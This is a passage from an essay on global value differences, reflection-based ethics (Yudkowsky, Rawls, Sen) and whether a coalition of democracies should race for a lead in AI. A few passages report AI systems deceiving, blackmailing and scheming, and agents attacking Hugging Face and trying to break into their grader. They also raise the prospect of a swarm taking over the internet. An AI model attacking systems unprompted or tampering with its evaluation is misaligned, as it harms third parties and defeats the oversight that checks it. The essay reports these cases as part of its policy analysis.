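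Values have diverged mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region have become more alike. The divergence seems to have slowed gradually rather than stopped. In the 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. These figures describe only national averages, so if people within each country have also come to disagree more, the share of variation that lies between countries will have risen by less.

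### Rare views

Some of the people who could matter most for the long-run future hold rare views, and a small difference between national averages can mean a large difference in how many people hold such views. If a trait is normally distributed within every country and worldwide, with a worldwide standard deviation of 1 and 10% of its variance between countries, then country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1). The standard deviation within each country is about 0.95 (the square root of 0.9).

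Worldwide, about 32 people in a million score at least 4 above the world average. In a country whose average is 0.32 above the world's, that score is (4 − 0.32)/0.95, or about 3.9, national standard deviations above the average, and about 52 citizens in a million reach it, 1.6 times the world rate. In a country whose average is 0.32 below the world's, it is (4 + 0.32)/0.95, or about 4.5, national standard deviations above the average, and fewer than 3 in a million reach it, about one-twelfth of the world rate. The proportional drop in the low country is bigger than the rise in the high one because people within a country vary less than humanity as a whole, which by itself makes extreme views of every kind somewhat rarer.

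The table gives the number of such people in a population of 100 million.

| Score above the world average | World | High country | Low country |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 2.3 million | 3.8 million | 730,000 |
| At least 3 | 135,000 | 233,000 | 24,000 |
| At least 4 | 3,200 | 5,200 | 270 |

If the share is 20%, which is closer to the corrected figures for most economic preferences, the low country would have only about 33 people who score at least 4, and the high country about 3,600, barely more than the world average. Most countries would have far fewer of these people than expected from their population, and a few countries with unusually high averages would have many more.

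In the model of powerholders, the outcome for a large group depends on its ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals. If the two lay at opposite ends of one such trait, each at least 4 standard deviations from the world average, and 10% of the trait's variance were between countries, the bodhisattvas would get about 95% of the distant galaxies if the powerholders came from the high country and about 5% if they came from the low one. If both lay at the same end, perhaps because both are unusually ambitious, the ratio would be the same in every country.

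Unusual combinations of ordinary traits can be just as unevenly spread across countries. Suppose a moral outlook requires a score of at least 2 on each of three traits that are independent of each other within each country. In a country that is high on all three, the outlook would be almost five times as common as it is worldwide. In a country that is low on all three, it would be about one-thirtieth as common as it is worldwide. Countries tend to be high or low on related traits together. In the Global Preference Survey, for example, national averages for altruism and positive reciprocity have a correlation of 0.71.

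Nobody has tested whether traits follow a bell curve this far from the average. If they do, even the Global Preference Survey, with its 80,000 respondents, would include only two or three people who score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean on a given trait. Many of its questions use a scale from 0 to 10, which cannot distinguish a person with a strong conviction from one who would give up everything for it. Rare outlooks also spread through families and communities, which makes them much more concentrated than a bell curve predicts. For example, most of the world's Jains, whose religion teaches non-violence towards all living things, live in India, so a project run by almost any other country would include very few of them.

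### Adding more countries

If a coalition's members were chosen at random, adding countries would quickly supply most of the variety that one nation lacks. If 10% of the world's variance on a trait lies between countries, ten random countries of equal size would together contain about 99% of that variance, and their joint average would be as close to humanity's as the average of a hundred random people.

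Rich democracies are not a random selection of countries, but a coalition of them could stand in for humanity quite well on some traits. One possible coalition is the 14 countries that Falk and colleagues group as Western Europe or as the United States, Canada and Australia. If each country counts equally, their average altruism is almost exactly the world's, their averages for risk taking and both kinds of reciprocity are within a tenth of a standard deviation of the world's, and their average trust is slightly higher.

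Patience is the exception, since the average in the 14 countries is about half a standard deviation above the world's. If patience followed a bell curve, extremely patient people would be about three times as common in those countries as worldwide, and extremely impatient people about one-sixtieth as common. This might help a project that must plan for centuries, but it would still be a bias.

How well a coalition represents the world's values depends more on which democracies join than on how many do. On religion, sexuality and obedience, a coalition of rich Western countries would lean further from the rest of the world. Adding another rich Western country would do little to balance it, while admitting poorer democracies would do more. India alone has more people than Western Europe and North America combined, and Indians hold very different views on many of these questions.

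The views missing from a coalition are a reason to worry only to the extent that they are worth having, or that people have a right to a say whatever they believe. A coalition would still include some ethnonationalists, even though someone who thinks they would use power badly might want them all left out. This is because even when country accounts for 23% of the variance in values, the other 77% is between people in the same country.

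### What surveys cannot show

Surveys record what people say about the lives they have now. The Global Preference Survey asked respondents how much of an imaginary 1,000 euros they would donate, and which thank-you present, worth between 5 and 30 euros, they would give a stranger who had helped them. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with the resources of a galaxy. Two people who would each donate 100 euros might make completely different choices once they had everything they wanted for themselves, and one of them might have kept the other 900 euros only because they needed it for rent.

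The altruism questions also don't specify who should benefit, so a generous person may have only compatriots in mind when answering. A later section covers a survey of how far people's concern extends to strangers.

Surveys can't show which differences in values would survive reflection. If national differences come mainly from upbringing, income and what people have heard, time and information might shrink them, and one nation could end up close to what humanity as a whole would choose. But if people's religion shapes which arguments they find convincing, reflection might leave the widest gaps unchanged or widen them.

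Over the past 40 years, countries with similar income per person have held similar values, which is weak evidence that some national differences might fade if everyone became rich. But within Europe, richer countries have values that are more unusual by world standards, and in Asia and Africa there is no clear link between a country's income and how unusual its values are.

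## Are liberal democratic values close to what humanity would endorse on reflection?

Some supporters of control by democracies think that most people, given enough information and time, would come to share the values these countries already profess, such as individual rights, tolerance and equality. Others think that elections, free speech and independent courts give people the best conditions for reflection, whatever they conclude.

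People can accept either claim and reject the other. A devout Catholic who expects honest inquiry to lead everyone to the Church can support free debate while doubting that it will lead to liberalism. Someone convinced that equality and rights are correct might think a wise ruler would secure them sooner than voters would. Which claim is true also affects how a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage should use its power. If the content claim is true, the coalition could write liberal rights into its AI permanently and lose little. If only the institutions claim is true, it should keep discussion open and make as few permanent decisions as possible.

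The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defines beneficial AGI partly as AI that protects individual rights and partly as AI that helps people reason, decide and cooperate. Members would also have to replace the treaty with a lasting arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### What we would want if we knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of all humanity. He meant what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

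The AI would predict how billions of people would develop and argue with one another, and act where their wishes agreed. A wish would count for less if the AI couldn't predict it reliably, if it contradicted the person's other wishes, or if the person today wouldn't understand it. A firm wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky called these rules provisional.

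Yudkowsky argues for including everyone because people in every age have accepted practices that horrified their descendants. The programmers of a superintelligence will have moral blind spots too, and if they write their own principles into it, their mistakes may last forever. They also have no reason to favour their own principles that a rival group couldn't give for its own. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. The programmer would never follow the Qur'an, so the best they could do is tell him to extrapolate what all of humanity would want. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow that advice himself.

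This reasoning counts against acting on the content claim, even for someone who believes it. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would choose a bill of rights for its AI, but he refuses to write one in advance, because if he wrote down ten rights he "would get at least three Wrong". He also worries the extrapolation might show that only 20% of people would become kind on reflection, and that the rest would let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The most he would allow as a safeguard is a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted result and switch the AI off.

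He does have reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because they have the facts wrong, reason badly or act on impulses they wish they didn't have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he accepts that there may be nothing that humanity as a whole wants.

It is also hard to say what counts as becoming wiser. One person would send a confused friend to church, another to a class on logic. Yudkowsky would start from each person's own idea of wisdom, let a slightly wiser version of that person improve on it, and repeat the process. People who start with different ideas of wisdom could disagree more at every step.

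Nobody can run this procedure yet, so it can't be used to check whether liberal democratic values are close to what humanity would endorse on reflection. Running it also wouldn't require a democracy, because a dictator's engineers could do it as well as anyone else's, although a dictator would have less reason than most rulers to hand the decision to everyone else.

### What liberal and other societies could both accept

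In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls asks how liberal societies should treat societies that are not liberal. He describes an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan, where citizens do not have equal political rights. Only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but people of other religions worship without fear and can become senior army officers. The government consults representatives of each group and must give serious answers to their objections.

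Rawls calls a society like this decent if it meets two conditions. It must not be aggressive towards other countries. Its legal system must secure basic human rights, impose genuine moral duties on everyone, and have judges who sincerely believe that the law serves the common good. The rights on his list are life, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, some freedom of conscience, and equal treatment of similar cases, but not the right to an equal vote.

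Rawls thinks liberal countries should accept decent nonliberal ones as equals and not press them to become liberal. Pressure would deny them respect and cause contempt on one side and resentment on the other. It is also unnecessary, because dissenters in a decent society can speak and officials must reply, so the society can reform itself. If liberal democracy is better, as Rawls believes, a decent society that feels respected is more likely to see its advantages and move towards it.

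Rawls offers this last step, a cautious version of the content claim, as a hope. He expects much less agreement on religion and philosophy, because he thinks free institutions normally leave people with many reasonable but incompatible views. Free reflection might therefore bring people to agree on a fair political system without agreeing on what makes life worthwhile or how to use distant galaxies. Agreement between liberal and decent countries is narrower still, covering only a short list of rights and rules for keeping the peace.

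Even this agreement is partly a matter of definition. Rawls works out the principles from a liberal starting point and then asks whether decent societies would accept them, but he has already defined decent societies as peaceful and respectful of human rights. He excludes aggressive states, says that many fundamentalists could never be reconciled to his scheme, and doesn't assume that any real country is decent. Catherine Audard describes two opposite criticisms of the book. One is that his standard of decency excuses too many limits on human rights. The other, which she attributes to cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess, is that he applies a liberal idea to cultures that may not accept it.

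Rawls replies that a principle's origin doesn't matter if it requires of other societies only what they can grant without accepting an inferior position. No government, he says, can object that being treated as an equal by other countries is a Western idea. This is a good answer about relations between countries, but it does much less to show that people everywhere would endorse equality between men and women, or between believers and unbelievers, inside their own country.

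### Learning by arguing

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that a value is universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, whether or not they do now. Gandhi, for example, called non-violence a universal value though he knew that most people did not practise it. On this definition, a poll can't show that democracy isn't a universal value, since people may not have considered it properly. But a supporter of strict obedience could defend obedience in the same way, so the definition has to be backed by good arguments for the particular value.

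Sen argues that democracy is valuable because taking part in politics is a valuable part of human life in itself, and because elections and a free press make governments respond to suffering. He points out that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine, whereas nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61 while the government left its mistaken policies in place for three years.

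Sen's third argument bears directly on the institutions claim. People need discussion to work out what they need and what they owe to others, so they don't arrive at politics with fixed values. In the Indian state of Kerala, public debate about the effects of high birth rates, especially on young women, helped to persuade families to have fewer children. By the time Sen wrote, Kerala had reached a fertility rate of 1.7 children per woman without coercion, lower than China's 1.9.

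Kerala is good evidence that open debate can change what people want, but weaker evidence that it brings them closer to the right values. The parents were deciding something that affected their own lives, and most of them could read, which Sen says helped greatly. Few voters have as much reason to think hard about the rights of digital minds or the use of other solar systems.

Forethought goes further than Sen and says that rule by democratic countries is more likely to bring "extensive moral reflection, compromise and trade" than rule by authoritarian ones. Its note doesn't argue for this, but an argument is easy to supply. Reflection depends on hearing criticism, and democracies protect critics. Parties usually need votes from people who disagree with them, so they have to compromise. Moral trade needs secure rights, because nobody can bargain with a ruler who is free to take back what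 he has given.

Each step is plausible as a comparison, but each assumes that democracy is working well. A party with a safe majority can ignore everyone else, and voters have little reason to study a question that one vote won't decide. The discussion may also leave out most of the people affected, as it would under Forethought's own plan. The whole argument depends on democracies remaining democratic once they have superintelligence, which a later section examines.

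### Other traditions of good government

Lee Kuan Yew, the former leader of Singapore, said that East Asian ideas of society and government differ fundamentally from Western ones, and argued that authoritarian systems are better at producing economic development. Other advocates of what became known as "Asian values" hold that Asians have traditionally valued discipline over political freedom. On this view, a government earns its authority by keeping order and making people better off, and elections are at most a means to those ends.

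Sen disputes both the economics and the history. Comparative studies find no clear relation between democracy and growth, and Botswana, with the best growth record in Africa when he wrote, was a democracy. He also quotes Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values like to cite. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." When a governor praised a man for reporting that his own father had stolen a sheep, Confucius replied that honest fathers and sons among his people covered up for each other. So Confucius did not treat obedience to the state as the highest duty.

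These passages fall short of supporting full democracy, though. The adviser who tells the truth is speaking to an unelected prince, and he speaks out of duty rather than a right shared by all subjects. Sen's other examples are similar. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for tolerance and the protection of minorities in inscriptions from the third century BC, but he was an absolute ruler. Sen acknowledges that authoritarian writings are easy to find in Asia, but says they are just as easy to find in Western writers such as Plato and Aquinas.

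Religious thinkers have defended tolerance on different grounds. For Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society, Rawls borrowed from principles that Roy Mottahedeh discusses in an essay on an Islamic theory of toleration. Under these principles, God wills the differences between religions, only God may punish wrong belief, and communities of different faiths must respect one another. A Muslim can accept this without believing that individuals should be free to choose their own way of life. Rawls also observes that consultation in Islamic politics has often been used to secure subjects' loyalty to the caliph or to find out how strong the opposition was, which falls short of giving subjects a share in decisions.

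Agreement across traditions therefore seems wider on tolerance and honest criticism than on equal political rights. This supports the institutions claim more than the content claim, because reflection needs critics who can speak safely. Reflection may not need every adult to have a vote, although rulers have often stopped listening to people without one.

### Wealth, power and heritage

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), the political scientist Christian Welzel tries to explain why liberal values spread. He calls them emancipative values, which emphasise free choice and equal opportunities. According to the blogger Winton Bates (2014), Welzel measures them with twelve World Values Survey questions about autonomy, choice, equality and people's say in decisions. The questions cover, for example, protecting free speech and giving people more influence over government and their workplace.

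Welzel and Inglehart (2013) argue in *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation* that new technology gives ordinary people more resources, and so more opportunities and fewer threats. Freedom then becomes useful to them, so they come to value it and win legal guarantees for it. Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) test the theory on support for reproductive freedoms, which religious and other opponents resisted for an exceptionally long time. Support for these freedoms emerged later than other emancipative values but has risen fastest.

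If this is right, liberal values have spread because people became richer and more secure, and argument may have had little to do with it. A defender of the content claim could answer that fear and poverty distort judgement, and that security lets people see what they cared about all along. For example, someone who expects famine or war may support a harsh protector and regret it later. But perhaps values follow interests, and people who have no use for freedom are making no mistake when they don't want it. Welzel's theory fits both interpretations. If the second is right, AI could reverse the trend if it made people rich but left them few decisions to make.

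The widening gap between countries' values since 1981 also makes it harder to expect that prosperity will soon bring them together. But poorer countries may be following the same path later. Leuphana's *Bright Prospects for Democracy* (2021) reports Welzel's view that education and prosperity strengthen emancipative values in the long run.

Power could have spread these values too. Rich countries have famous universities, popular films and money to lend, so other people might copy their beliefs as they copy their products. In *Freedom Rising*, Welzel rejects the idea that indoctrination or elite manipulation produced the trend. India's history gives his view some support. Britain doubted that Indians could govern themselves, but Indians built a democracy after the British left. In the mid-1970s an Indian government suspended many political and civil rights, partly on the grounds that the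 poor cared more about bread. Sen reports that the voters, among the poorest in the world, firmly rejected this in an election fought largely on that issue. Prosperity alone can't easily explain why such poor voters defended liberal rights.

Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future is Democratic*, finds that a country's cultural zone explains about 70% of the differences between countries in how democratic or autocratic they are. This has hardly changed in 120 years. A Western liberal who expects reflection to lead everyone to Western liberalism should be suspicious of that expectation, because people elsewhere can be equally sure that reflection will lead to their own views, like Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers, who expected everyone to accept Islam eventually.

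Still, Western heritage did not make today's liberal values inevitable. Sen dates the Western consensus on democracy to the period since the Enlightenment, especially the last century or so. Women in Switzerland could not vote in national elections until 1971. That people in the West changed their minds about women's suffrage within living memory is a reason to think that people elsewhere could too, and that Western values may change further.

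### What polls on democracy show

*Exchange*, a reply to critics by Welzel and his co-authors, reports that support for democracy worldwide has stayed very high, with no lasting decline over time or between generations. This seems to favour the content claim, but people can mean different things by democracy. In a 2023 survey of 24 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, a median of 31% of people supported rule by a strong leader or the military. If support for democracy is as high as Welzel says, some of these people probably support democracy too.

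Some people may want elections but dislike the courts, parliaments and minority rights that stop an elected leader from doing as he likes. Welzel argues that emancipative values tie support for democracy more closely to liberal principles, and that people who hold these values are more likely to resist a leader who tries to limit democratic freedoms. His evidence suggests that these values are becoming more common with each generation in most of the world. So people now support elections more strongly than the other parts of liberal democracy, and no poll asks what they would think after years of study and argument.

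### Those who cannot vote

Sen argues that democracies prevent famines because hungry people can vote, protest and talk to journalists. Animals can do none of these things, and democracies have allowed factory farming on an enormous scale. If open debate reliably led people towards better values, and animal suffering matters as much as many philosophers think, we might expect debate to have stopped this. Defenders of democracy can answer that debate is slow and that campaigners in free countries can at least publish what happens on farms. Concern for animals also seems stronger in Western countries than in most authoritarian ones, though the United States does not fit this pattern well.

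Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that future people might regard as crimes. But his plan would start from existing humans and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens, so animals would still depend on people's kindness. Digital minds may soon be in the same position, with no vote and owners who profit from denying that they can suffer.

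### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

The distinction between the two claims matters when people compare a future led by the United States with one led by the Chinese Communist Party. Some who prefer American leadership concede that most people in the Chinese-led future might live well. Optimists hope that a single secure ruler would govern more gently, and a party with superintelligence might likewise police speech less and avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine of 1958–61. But authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when their power was secure. At best, this future might resemble what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism, which respects most human rights but gives people no meaningful role in political decisions.

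The main argument against control of advanced AI by the Chinese Communist Party is that the best futures may be very unlike the present, and reaching them would take moral discoveries that no current ideology contains. Under party control, a handful of leaders would hold nearly all the power and would seldom hear ideas that threatened them. Democracies are more open to strange new views, including the idea that animals and future people matter. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, which suggests that the obstacle is party rule rather than Chinese culture. The argument therefore depends on the claim that democratic institutions are more open to new moral ideas. If that claim is correct, a democratic China might lead as well as the United States.

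Direct comparisons of national values are less convincing. In one ranking of 24 large countries by charitable giving, China came last with 0.03% of GDP, compared with 1.44% for the United States. The two countries' economies and customs differ so much that the ranking is weak evidence of how their citizens would use great wealth.

People who doubt the case for American leadership point out that Western democracy may not survive advanced AI either. Power could become concentrated in the West too, or groups with their own AI might break away and found self-sufficient colonies where nobody could stop them from being cruel. Some doubters are torn between an American-led future and a Chinese-led one, or even lean slightly towards the latter. They also worry that belief in eternal punishment is more prominent in the West.

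An online survey in several countries tested this worry about the West. Its questions included whether respondents would create a system that makes "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether we should create hell if it did not exist. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed with such statements, compared with about 10% to 14% of Americans, even though most people in China are atheist or agnostic. If the answers are reliable, the worry applies more to China than to the United States.

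A critic raised doubts, pointing to a published survey table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers explained that this table included nearly all 2,980 participants, many of them inattentive. Their main results used 1,084 people, after removing those who failed two attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or seriously contradicted themselves. In the filtered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 10% of people deserve such pain. The critic replied that if Chinese participants had been much more careless in the full sample, the remaining Chinese answers were probably less reliable too.

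Random clicking can't easily explain the main result. To count, a respondent had to agree with the statement about hell, choose "Forever" from 11 durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserve this fate. Someone choosing at random would pick "Forever" only about one time in 11, so random answers would tend to lower the figures. Including the inattentive respondents also barely changed the results. A habit of agreeing with every statement, or of always choosing the last option, could raise the figures, and such habits may be more common in some countries than in others. The gap between the two countries is only a few percentage points, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

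The size of the minority in both countries is more worrying than the gap. Under party rule, ordinary citizens' wishes for eternal punishment would count for little, and the survey did not measure what the leaders want. In a democracy, the minority would have to persuade a majority or bargain with one. But if every citizen received resources to use as they liked, a nation of 100 million with 10% in favour would contain ten million people who might try to build a hell. To prevent the worst outcome, liberal institutions would have to limit what people could do with their share, as well as protect their freedom to use it.

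Reflection might change these people's minds. One suggestion for testing this is to have the respondents who consistently favour eternal punishment talk to an AI system that asks about their reasons and gently offers views more opposed to suffering. If many changed their minds and still held the new view months later, this would be some evidence that the wish for eternal punishment weakens on reflection. But the AI would also have to argue the other side equally well to a second group, or the study would measure only how easily it can persuade people.

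## What are the cases for and against a lead by democracies?

People who present the choice as one between an American-led future and a Chinese-led one assume that somebody will lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known plan for making sure that democracies lead. He called it the entente strategy, after the title of a paper that RAND was about to publish.

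Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for advanced chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share of AI's benefits, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compares this offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would lose allies until they preferred to give up the contest and take the benefits rather than fight a stronger enemy. If the lead lasted, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

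Amodei also hoped that autocracies would change from within. Democracies could offer people there AI services that their governments could not block, including expert advice for dissidents on undermining a dictator. But he saw no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy by itself, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

The strategy depends on five claims:

1. Whoever leads in AI will be able to dominate other countries.
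2. Democracies can gain a clear lead and keep it, mainly by controlling chips.
3. The world would be much better off if democracies led than if an autocracy did.
4. The coalition will be able to control the AI it builds.
5. Rivals will end up accepting the coalition's terms, and will not attack or sabotage it before then.

The claim that a democratic lead would be better depends partly on a value judgement and partly on how democracies behave once they are dominant, which later sections examine. The other claims are empirical. Researchers can measure the gap between American and Chinese models and how often AI systems disobey, but they have much less evidence about whether a lead would bring domination or what a cornered rival would do.

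### Would a lead in AI bring domination?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who act ten times as fast as anyone else. He finds it hard to see how other states could defend themselves if one state's military controlled such AI and no other state had anything similar. That state could build swarms of autonomous drones, search everyone's communications for dissent, and win people over with propaganda tailored to each of them.

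Nuclear weapons might prevent such a conquest. Amodei worries that AI could locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. His argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that domination is likely. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about an American lead.

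*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. Amodei argues that each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Under the projections of tenfold faster progress described earlier, a lead of a few months would be worth several years, but those projections rest on limited data.

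A country that represses its own people doesn't necessarily threaten anyone else. The American magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and complains that he wants to strengthen a US government that had just invaded a sovereign country. But Amodei's case rests only partly on the danger of conquest. He also fears that, even if several powers balanced one another, each could use AI to repress its own population so thoroughly that people could never overthrow it. This is a reason to care about how China governs its own citizens, so the strategy aims at much more than self-defence.

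### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Since 2024, Amodei has changed his mind about how democracies should get their lead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of American models at lower cost in early 2025, he argued this made controls on chip exports even more important. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, also said access to chips was the main thing the United States could control.

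By 2026 he was more worried about democracies themselves. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors who might misuse it to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. A government normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials to repress its citizens, and AI could remove that check. He would still arm democracies with AI, but he would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He also fears that a handful of people could run a drone army by themselves.

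In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

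Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, and companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. A later section covers those agreements.

He still wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The lead would now come less from going faster and more from holding China back. He wants the United States to sell China no advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation. In a follow-up essay he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, as the blogger Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second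 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, stands to gain from some of these measures. It competes with Chinese developers, and limits that applied to all its American rivals would help protect its place among the leading companies. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but estimates from people outside the industry deserve more weight than his.

### A lead for the United States alone

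The US government also wants a lead, but mainly for the United States. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

The case for the United States going alone is mostly about speed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". A coalition would have to spend some of those months negotiating over money, secrets and votes, and each new member would give spies another target. The leading companies are already American. Anyone who thinks the United States is more likely than its allies to use AI well has another reason to keep control there.

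But the United States doesn't own the whole supply chain. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* names Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML as sources of the democracies' lead in hardware. Washington therefore needs its allies' help to keep the best chips away from China, though it could try to get that help without giving them a vote. Going alone would also leave the project with only one government's safeguards against a takeover from within.

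In September 2026, American policy towards China was looser than Amodei wanted. NDTV reports that the US government restricted exports of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines but was open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing avoided in order to develop its own industry. Washington had held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and sanctions on Chinese companies that had systematically distilled American models. It had reason to be careful, because China supplies rare earths for missiles and drones, as well as many components for American data centres.

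American policy towards other countries didn't amount to an entente either. Chinese companies could rent American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, where Trump had alienated many governments with tariffs a year earlier. When the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt, Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. This looks more like competition for customers than Amodei's proposal to offer benefits in return for support for democracy.

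### If nobody can control the winner

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy would fail by its own standards and is against American national security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. He argues that if nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, the coalition would gain nothing by winning the race, because it couldn't control its own AI.

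To see how much depends on this, let S again be the chance of avoiding disaster. Let w be the chance that democracies finish ahead of an authoritarian rival, V the value of the future if they do, and A its value if the rival does:

Expected value = S × [w × V + (1 − w) × A]

S multiplies everything else, so a better chance of winning adds nothing to the expected value when S is zero. Suppose V is 0.4 and A is 0.05, as in the invented example earlier, and S is 0.05. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds 0.007 to the expected value. Raising S to 0.15 while w stays at 0.5 adds 0.0225, about three times as much.

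The choice is closer when control is easier. Suppose a coalition racing at full speed has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster and a 90% chance of winning, for an expected value of about 0.26. If slowing down by itself raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 80%, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of winning stayed above about 77%. Two people who agree about Chinese and American government could therefore disagree about racing, because one thinks AI is harder to control or that slowing down would shrink the lead more.

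The evidence so far shows that control can fail. Amodei writes that developers have seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and scheme. He rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because arguments from first principles have often failed to predict what AI systems do. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. This brings him closer to Tegmark than he was in 2024. Amodei's plan now depends on whether a year or two of extra work would make AI safe enough, and no incident so far can settle that.

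Even a careful coalition would remain exposed to accidents elsewhere. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would harm members and non-members alike. It argues that a closed group of states will struggle to get the verification and legitimacy it needs to manage such risks. A coalition might train its own AI cautiously and still have no way to check a laboratory in an excluded country.

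### Sabotage, and promises that rivals can't trust

A bid for dominance could also start the war its supporters hope to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. They introduce the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states don't bid for dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

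Suppose a rival values its present independence at 1, defeat in a war at 0, and life under the coalition's terms at T. If an attack on the coalition's data centres has a chance s of preserving the rival's independence and otherwise ends in defeat, attacking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than T. T depends on how much the rival trusts the coalition. Suppose the terms would be worth 0.6 to the rival if the coalition kept its promises and nothing if it broke them. A rival that saw a 50% chance of the coalition keeping its promises would attack if the attack had more than a 30% chance of success. A rival that saw a 90% chance would attack only if the attack had more than a 54% chance of success.

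Chinese leaders have good reasons to distrust the coalition's offer, since the coalition would need their cooperation only until it won, and its terms might include the end of their rule. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a strategy of using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then using the same technology to weaken their hold at home. Amodei's own words support this reading. He wants dissidents to have tools that dictators can't block, and democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Many Chinese people might welcome that, but the party's leaders would decide whether to accept the bargain.

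The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the September essay's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Slowing down should give a rival less reason to panic, but widening a lead makes a rival more afraid, and Amodei asks the United States to do both at once.

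The coalition could make its promises more believable by giving rivals something to keep, such as chips or copies of its models. This would shrink its lead, so the coalition would have to choose between being far ahead and being trusted. Letting rivals inspect its data centres would shrink the lead less, as long as the inspectors didn't steal anything.

### Would China race anyway?

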